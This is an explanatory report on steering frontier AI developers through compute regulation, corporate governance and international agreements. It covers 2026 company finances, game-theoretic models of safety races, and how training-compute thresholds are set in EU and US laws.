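# Compute, corporate governance and international coordination as levers for steering advanced AI

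## The developers, the market pressure on them and the three levers

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These are large general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they are trained on specialised chips that fill whole data centres. Governments, company directors and diplomats all want some say over what these companies build, how fast and with what precautions. They have three main levers, meaning ways to change what a frontier developer does: regulating the computing power that the models need, shaping who owns and controls the companies, and making agreements between states.

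The list of companies at the frontier changes over time. In late 2026 it includes OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX, which owns the business behind the Grok chatbot. Researchers who left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely founded Anthropic in 2021, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and the two companies have competed closely ever since. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are behind the US leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the usual gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months, and the gap between the leading US companies at only a few months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These are estimates from one executive with a stake in the matter. Whether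 the Chinese companies count as frontier developers depends on how broadly "near" the frontier is defined.

### What the chips do

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and by extension the chips and data centres that supply it. Developers first train a model by feeding it vast amounts of text, images and other data while the chips adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until it performs well. People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For example, if a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip is capable of a thousand trillion operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, the run takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or a 7 followed by 25 zeros.

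Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. A single copy needs far less hardware than training did, but a popular product runs many copies at once. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference across all users generally costs many times what training costs. By contrast, Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), estimated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The two claims can both be true, because the $5.93 billion covers much more than the final training run of any one model, including some inference that Anthropic runs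 for itself.

The same chips run safety tests and serve paying customers, which matters for a regulator. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It also told investors that customers want more than it can supply, so chips used for safety testing could otherwise be bringing in revenue.

### How strong the market pressure is

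Market pressure is the revenue, investment, staff or lead that a developer expects to lose if it delays or restricts its systems while rivals do not. Because it is an expectation, it does not appear in any accounts. Related financial figures give an idea of its size, but their reliability varies widely.

Anthropic's revenue figures are the firmest. On 26 October 2026 the company published its prospectus, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits and penalties. *From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026) gives company figures of $16.96 billion in revenue for the third quarter and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. These are still interim figures, which US companies ordinarily publish unaudited.

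OpenAI is not publicly traded, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to one unnamed person cited in a Bloomberg story that The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. By the end of November its annualized revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Annualized revenue, or "run rate", scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year, and it is not audited. The two companies also count revenue differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

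OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in losses than in sales. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, according to one unnamed source, while Anthropic lost $567 million (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). People familiar with OpenAI's finances expect it to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). A company burning that much cash depends on investors continuing to believe that it will win.

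Two leading developers lost momentum in the second half of 2026, and people who follow them closely blamed their models both times. This is some evidence that customers leave when a model falls behind. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from more than 140% to 47%, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed to a temporary dip in the practical quality of its models relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI's revenue then stalled after September, and insiders blamed the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. One of them said that revenue was running about 20% below the internal forecast, as the Korean reporter 박 (2026) wrote in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Other factors may also have contributed to these slowdowns, since OpenAI had cut prices aggressively, summer may depress business use, and demand for coding tools may be nearing saturation.

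On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. Six weeks is a sizeable fraction of a lead of a few months, and Mathur reported that Amodei made this point himself.

Spending plans add to the pressure, because companies commit to data centres years before they know what the data centres will earn. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That figure comes from company guidance, which they revise every quarter, and it includes some spending on things other than AI. Most of the third quarter's spending went on chips and server sites, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon and Microsoft matter here chiefly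 because they rent compute to frontier developers.

The long-term commitments are larger still. Anthropic redacted the total in its October prospectus. Reuters had already reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential draft, and MarketWatch then added up the deals and got as much as $807 billion. IBTimes UK, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, explained that the two numbers are calculated on different bases and that the second mixes firm obligations with possible spending. Anthropic later disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030; the figure appears in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. OpenAI has reportedly committed about $750 billion to the end of the decade, but there is no public filing for that number.

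Half of $900.9 billion, spread over the roughly four years to the end of 2030, is more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in its best quarter so far works out at $68 billion a year, so it has to keep growing just to pay for what it has ordered. Understanding AI estimated in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) that annual revenue must reach the hundreds of billions to recoup the outlay. Pausing would not eliminate the bills, because about 80% of the spending in the earlier Reuters figure was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

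Anthropic has a financial cushion, since its share sale in November and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion. Investors also do not always push developers to build more and faster. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes how Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value, about $500 billion, in a day in late October after its results combined heavy AI spending with weak growth in search. Such pressure from investors may slow the building of data centres, but it gives a developer no reason to hold back a model that it has already paid to train, and if anything gives it a reason to release the model sooner.

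### Three levers and who holds them

Compute regulation is mainly a lever for governments, especially those with chip designers, chip factories or large data centres on their territory. They can restrict who buys chips, attach duties to large training runs or require reports from companies that rent out computing power. The main argument for working through compute comes from a paper by Sastry and colleagues, several of whom were at OpenAI when they wrote it. The paper compares compute with the other inputs to a model, which it considers harder to govern. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are published anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to an encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed. Skilled people are scarce, but a government that tried to ration them would come into conflict with freedom of association and of thought.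 Chips are physical objects, and the paper bases its case on four properties that follow from this.

First, large-scale compute is detectable. Frontier training takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of power, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 there were only about 140 data centres in the size class used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. Second, compute is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can refuse to let others use it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that one user occupies is unavailable to another. Third, it is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs. Fourth, its supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the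 finished model, on all four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper's ratings are judgements that compare compute with its alternatives, so a "high" does not mean that control is easy. The paper then argues for regulating development, while the activity is still large and visible, even though most industries face rules on the finished product. Its first reason is that a copy of a trained model runs on modest hardware and can spread by publication or theft, after which no regulator could find every computer running it. Its second is that some harms, such as those from a pathogen designed with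 a model, would spread far beyond the place where someone used it.

The paper also lists the weaknesses of compute as a lever. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, some specialised models are dangerous without needing much of it, and controls give their targets a motive to smuggle chips or build a rival supply chain. Powers over compute could also end up in too few hands or expose private data. Anthropic's shared pool of chips makes inspection harder, because an inspector who counts the hardware can work out how large a model a company could train, but not what it is training.

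Corporate governance is the lever closest to the decision. Directors, founders and voting shareholders hold it, while legislatures and courts decide what directors owe and to whom. Those holders can choose a legal form such as the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. They can also distribute votes so that investors alone cannot override the company's mission, as Anthropic has done by giving its seven founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. People inside a company can stop a training run on the day they decide to, which is faster than any outside regulator is likely to act. But they can stop only their own company's runs, and their company bears all the market pressure that comes from stopping.

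Heads of government and their negotiators control international coordination. A country's laws bind only the developers within its reach, and a government may well hesitate to pass a strict law if it thinks a foreign rival will use the time to catch up. If Amodei's estimate is right, a pause of six to twelve months could use up the United States' entire lead over China. An agreement is meant to remove that fear by having each side accept limits on condition that the other does too. The parties then need verification, meaning ways to check compliance without relying on each other's word. Sastry and colleagues expect the compute lever to help here, because knowing more about who holds compute would make it easier for states to negotiate such agreements and carry them out.

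### Four tests, and a lorry

Four questions help compare such different levers: who can apply the lever, whom it reaches, whether a breach would be detected, and what consequences the violator would face. Road haulage is a familiar industry to test them on, because hauliers face market pressure too. A haulier whose drivers rest properly delivers later than one whose drivers do not.

European Union law limits a lorry driver to nine hours at the wheel in a day, or ten hours twice a week. Legislators can set these limits, and police and inspectors can enforce them at the roadside and in company offices. Among goods vehicles, the rule used to cover only those above 3.5 tonnes, which gave firms a reason to move loads into vans. In July 2026 the EU extended it to vans above 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders. Any rule that applies only above a certain size gives firms a reason to stay below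 it, and this includes rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute.

Inspectors can detect breaches of driving-time rules because each lorry carries a tachograph, a sealed device that records driving time. Some drivers have defeated it with a magnet on the sensor, so inspectors look for magnets. Without the device, they would have only the driver's word, which is roughly what outsiders have when they want to know what a frontier developer is running in its own data centres. A haulier that breaks the rules faces a fine and can lose its operating licence. Losing the licence matters more, because a firm can treat a small fine as a business expense but can't operate without a licence.

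Doing well on three of the tests does not make up for failing the fourth. A perfect tachograph would change little if the fine were less than the profit on one extra delivery. Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day at its third-quarter pace, so a $10 million fine would equal less than an hour and a half of revenue.

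## When competition defeats restraint

The fine needed to deter a frontier developer from breaking a rule depends on how much the developer would gain, which depends on what its rivals do. Releasing early may win a developer customers if its rivals wait, or keep it from losing customers if they don't. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps to work out whether a safeguard will survive this competition and, if not, what support it needs.

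### Two developers and four payoffs

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to hold back a new model for more safety work or rush it out, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The payoffs below are invented, and each represents everything the developer cares about, including revenue, staff, reputation and any harm to itself.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
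| A holds back | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A rushes | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by holding back and 10 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by holding back and 4 by rushing. A gets 2 more by rushing either way, so A rushes. B faces the same numbers and rushes too, and they end up with 4 each when they could have had 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still do better by rushing.

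A penalty helps if the expected penalty, the chance of detection times the size of the penalty, is more than 2. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other developer does, so neither has to trust the other. A regulator who catches half of all breaches must charge more than 4, and one who catches a tenth must charge more than 20. But a company cannot lose more than it has, so if the chance of detection is very low, even the largest possible penalty may be too small.

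Rewards, like penalties, can induce restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the technological leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in exchange not to pursue one kind of technology. They found that such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

### Changing one payoff

Now suppose a developer that rushes alone gets 7 instead of 10, because it bears part of the harm its rushed model causes. The other payoffs stay the same. If A expects B to rush, A still does better by rushing, getting 4 rather than 2. But if A expects B to hold back, A now does better by holding back too, getting 8 rather than 7. Both holding back is now stable, since neither developer gains by switching alone, but both rushing is still stable too.

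Which of the two happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back gives A an average payoff of 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 6*p*. Rushing gives 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. Holding back is better only when 3*p* is greater than 2, which means *p* must be above two thirds. If A puts the chance at 60%, it will rush, even though it would prefer that both held back and even if B has the same preference.

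When the lone rusher gets 10, the developers have a penalty problem, and someone has to make rushing less rewarding. When it gets 7, they have an assurance problem, and each needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back. Inspections can provide that reason. So can a conditional commitment, a promise to act with restraint that binds only if named others do the same, as long as each side can check that the other is keeping it. A penalty also helps with an assurance problem, and it can be smaller. An expected penalty of 1 lowers the confidence A needs in the other developer's restraint from two thirds to one third.

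Which problem a developer has depends on what it would do if it were certain that every rival had stopped. Public statements rarely settle this. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did. But a developer with a penalty problem also prefers 8 to 4, so it could honestly give the same answers even though it would then cheat on the pause.

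### What changes the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, listed five conditions that help companies hold back together: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, low exposure for a company that holds back alone, little advantage for one that rushes alone, and a large shared loss if everyone rushes. These correspond to *p* and the four payoffs.

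In the assurance problem, changing any payoff by one point in the helpful direction lowers the confidence each developer needs from two thirds to a half. A government could, for example, promise contracts to a developer that waits, which raises the 2 to a 3, or make developers liable for more of the harm they cause, which lowers the 7 to a 6. Both have the same effect on the threshold, so the government can choose whichever is cheaper.

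Markets and existing law may already penalize unsafe developers. Askell and colleagues point out that in most industries buyers pay less for unsafe products, courts award damages and a bad accident ruins a company's reputation. If these losses took 3 points from a lone rusher, they would turn the penalty problem into the assurance problem without any new law. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe developers may also be found out, in which case nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing.

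This is a serious objection to the claim that competition always reduces safety, but it relies on people detecting the problem. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge how safe a complex model is, and buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Safety probably sells best when customers are the ones harmed and can tell what caused the harm.

The figure of 10 is also based on the assumption that being first is worth a lot, which may be wrong. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They present their own analysis as a pessimistic case in which moving first has at least a moderate advantage. RAND researchers, who modelled competition between two economies over artificial general intelligence, warn against both overreacting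 to a lead that will soon disappear and underestimating the conditions that make an early lead last.

Talk of a race can also change *p*. If executives and officials keep saying that rivals will never slow down, a developer with an assurance problem may come to believe it, and its confidence can drop below two thirds. It then rushes, which looks to its rivals like proof that the talk was right. Askell and colleagues make a related point about their own assumption that companies want only profit. They consider it false and warn that it "can be self-fulfilling". In a penalty problem, the talk doesn't change the developer's choice, because the developer would have rushed anyway.

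### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the number of competitors and how much they know about each other, which a game between two developers with two choices each leaves out. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

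A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. The cut also raises the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. These two effects balance when the safety level equals μ divided by the product of enmity and *n*. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, every team settles on a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

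More teams make things worse here because each of them has a smaller chance of being the one that pays for its own carelessness. When μ is 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
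| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams gamble, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to make up for it. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The winner's safety level then equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.5 takes half of the possible precautions if enmity is 1, and all of them if enmity is 0.5. The model therefore already includes the possibility that a leader uses its lead to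 be more cautious.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used a different model and were less pessimistic about openness. In their model, states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. On balance, public information was safer than private information, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Neither result is an argument against inspection. Learning how capable a rival is can make a developer more reckless, but inspection can also show that the rival is holding back, which is the information needed to solve an assurance problem.

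The model of Armstrong and colleagues has one finish line and one choice of safety level, with no customers or regulators. Real developers release one AI system after another and can change course after each one. Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race, in which a company tries to stay ahead indefinitely. Developers still have an incentive to hurry, particularly when the gap is small, but a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

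### Laggards, and safety work that makes developers bolder

The company just behind the leader may be the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far less capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it takes the risk of using the technology early to try to gain the lead, and the risk to both states falls if it draws level.

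*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that laboratory participants who were losing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. In a similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, so a player who is one step behind can draw level with two unsafe moves if the leader plays safe. Participants in such a game are only a rough guide to how company directors behave, but the experimental result agrees with the theory.

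Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can fail to reduce overall risk because states then deploy riskier versions of it, an effect economists call risk compensation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports a milder version of this effect in a model of three competing AI companies. Raising the share of compute that every company spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The companies offset part of the benefit by raising the share they spent on capabilities from 50% to 75%. A safety requirement that leaves companies free to speed up may therefore reduce risk less than expected.

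### How danger and secrecy change the game

Which problem developers face depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that keep improving their technology until they stop for good. Each firm compares the proportional gain in profit from continuing with the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 4%, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

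So a penalty problem can turn into an assurance problem as the technology becomes more dangerous, even if the law doesn't change. This happens only if the firms recognise the danger. Both firms in the model know the risk exactly, but real developers disagree about it.

Firms in the model stop if they can see each other stop immediately, but if detection is slow enough, it can be rational for each to continue for ever, in which case disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. Two rational firms with little trust in each other race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never, and with a lot of trust, the chance that they race for ever becomes small.

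Faster detection can make a joint stop harder to sustain. A firm risks less by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for that confirmation, neither stops. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore undo a joint stop before detection is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. An agreement with a common stopping date could come under strain if its inspections get faster but don't reach that speed.

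Developers who can pause and resume have another reason to hold back, because each can punish the other by racing later. In the earlier penalty problem, if the two developers play every month and value next month's payoff at 90% of this month's, holding back for ever is worth 80 in total to each. A developer that rushes in secret gets 10 a month until its rival finds out, and 4 a month after that. Rushing is worth about 79 in total if the rival finds out after ten months, which is less than holding back, and about 81 if it takes eleven months, which is more.

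Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied this situation assuming that safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk from getting ahead of safety research is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, either racing or pacing can last, and if it is high, racing cannot. When pacing holds, the leader may stop and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that racing also tends to make developers more secretive. That secrecy would make a race harder to stop.

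### What one developer can do alone

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they race because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

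In one model, a company that credibly commits to moving more slowly can lead its rivals to slow down as well. Gan's model is less encouraging, because rivals' response to a little restraint depends on how much of the reward goes to the winner. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company would keep anyway, and speed up if it is less. Even when rivals slow down, they only partly match the restraint, and one company's restraint removes much less risk than a rule for everyone.

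Gan's calculations illustrate how much difference a common rule could make, but they are not a forecast. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule sets the pace for all three to maximise their combined payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed.

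Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may sincerely want regulation even while they spend billions on the race. Their requests can still be self-interested, because a rule that binds every competitor relieves each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

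## Setting a compute threshold that triggers regulation

A law on frontier AI has to specify which models it covers, preferably before anyone trains them. Several laws do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Developers plan the size of a large training run well in advance, so these duties can take effect before the run starts. Regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. By then, someone may have stolen or misused it.

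### What to count

For a language model, training compute in FLOP is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. The factor is 6 because, for each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

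Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) FLOP, or 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula counts only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. If this model had 2 trillion parameters in total, using that figure would give 4.8 × 10²⁶, five times too much. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticised the early rules for not specifying how to treat experts and recommended counting all of them. When the experts train together, counting them all still gives 9.6 × 10²⁵, because each token uses operations only in the experts it passes through. The count is harder to settle when a developer trains several models separately and then combines them, since a regulator could count either one model or the sum.

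Outsiders rarely know a closed model's parameter count or how many tokens it was trained on, so they often estimate training compute from the chips used, as in the earlier example of 20,000 chips running for 100 days. The main uncertainty is the share of each chip's speed that does useful work, which is usually a guess. The estimate for that run was 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40%, but it would be 5 × 10²⁵ at 30% and 10²⁶ at 58%. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers both methods, which partly answers Hooker's complaint that no policy explained how to measure FLOP.

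Lawmakers must also decide which stages of training count. Developers first pre-train a model on a vast general dataset, then refine it, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only pre-training. It argues that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, that refinement usually added only about 1% to the total, and that recounting after every refinement would be impractical. The EU and California count refinement as well. In the example, refinement worth 5% of pre-training would lift the total just above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

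### Where lawmakers drew the line

| Law | Threshold in training operations | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |

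The example model's training compute is almost ten times the European threshold and 4% below the American ones. A developer in that position could stay outside the American laws by training on slightly less data, with almost no loss in performance. Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. That argument applies much less to a developer just above the threshold than to one who would have to cut its compute by half.

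The thresholds differ because regulators wanted to cover different models. In 2024, a threshold of 10²⁵ covered models at the frontier, while 10²⁶ covered only models beyond it. At the optimistic chip rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10²⁵ cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. Hooker objected that no government had explained why it chose its number.

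The European threshold is also more flexible than California's. A model above 10²⁵ is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones or safe for some other reason. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California makes 10²⁶ part of the definition of a frontier model, so the law does not cover a model below that threshold, however capable it is.

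The EU uses a lower threshold of 10²³ to help decide which models count as general-purpose and so fall under lighter duties. The European Commission raised the threshold to this level after a public consultation. Its original reference examples had included several smaller models that universities and non-profits trained purely for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the law was meant for.

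Few models were above either main threshold at first. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported passing 10²⁵. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that threshold. No developer had officially reported a model at 10²⁶. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of such estimates, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ and estimated xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

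Outside estimates are accurate enough to show that Grok 4 is above the 10²⁶ threshold, since it would still be above it if the estimate were off by a factor of three. They are not accurate enough to show which side of the threshold the example model is on, so a law needs developers to report their own figures.

### Why a fixed line goes out of date

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, matching the example model will take less than 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.1 years. At a factor of 6 a year, it will take less than that after 1.3 years. A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching even the European threshold.

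Estimates of the real rate vary. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year. At that rate, the example would stay above 10²⁵ for more than four years. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was about eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, but their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to factors from 5.3 down to 1.8. In early 2025, Amodei guessed a factor of about 4 a year.

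Part of the disagreement is about what to hold constant. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out most of the benefit of refinement after pre-training. According to research that Heim and Koessler cite, refinement can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker looked at a public leaderboard, where the top score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Leaderboard scores probably overstate the gain, because developers can tune their models to the tests, but few people doubt that models of this size have improved.

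This suggests that regulators should lower their thresholds over time, but there are good reasons to raise them too. The compute that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover start-ups and academic groups. Regulators may also learn that models above the threshold are harmless, or society may get better at defending against them. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms can be a reason to move the threshold in either direction, because they make smaller training runs more dangerous but also bring more small developers within reach of any given threshold.

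Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If a government is worried about a particular capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as less compute is needed to train a model with that capability, unless defences improve. If it wants to examine models with unprecedented capabilities, the threshold should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. The EU AI Act is closer to the second aim because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

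A compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs soon stops covering older dangerous capabilities. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, and each year the largest run grows fourfold while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third. A capability that takes exactly the threshold amount of compute today will take a twelfth of the new threshold a year from now. That may be acceptable if a year of experience has shown how to handle the risk, but the threshold would rise even if it hadn't.

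Someone must also have the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can change it itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. In California, a state agency recommends changes but the legislature must pass them. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing thresholds at least every couple of months, which is much faster than most legislatures work. Hooker proposes automatically adjusting the threshold to a percentile of the models released each year. That avoids delay, but it would catch roughly the same share of models each year, however many of them were dangerous.

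### Capability that training compute misses

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by using more inference on each task. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, do this by working through a problem at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses a rule of thumb that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as five times more pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference (four tenfold increases) would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would perform like a model above every threshold in the table, even though its training compute exceeds only the threshold for biological models.

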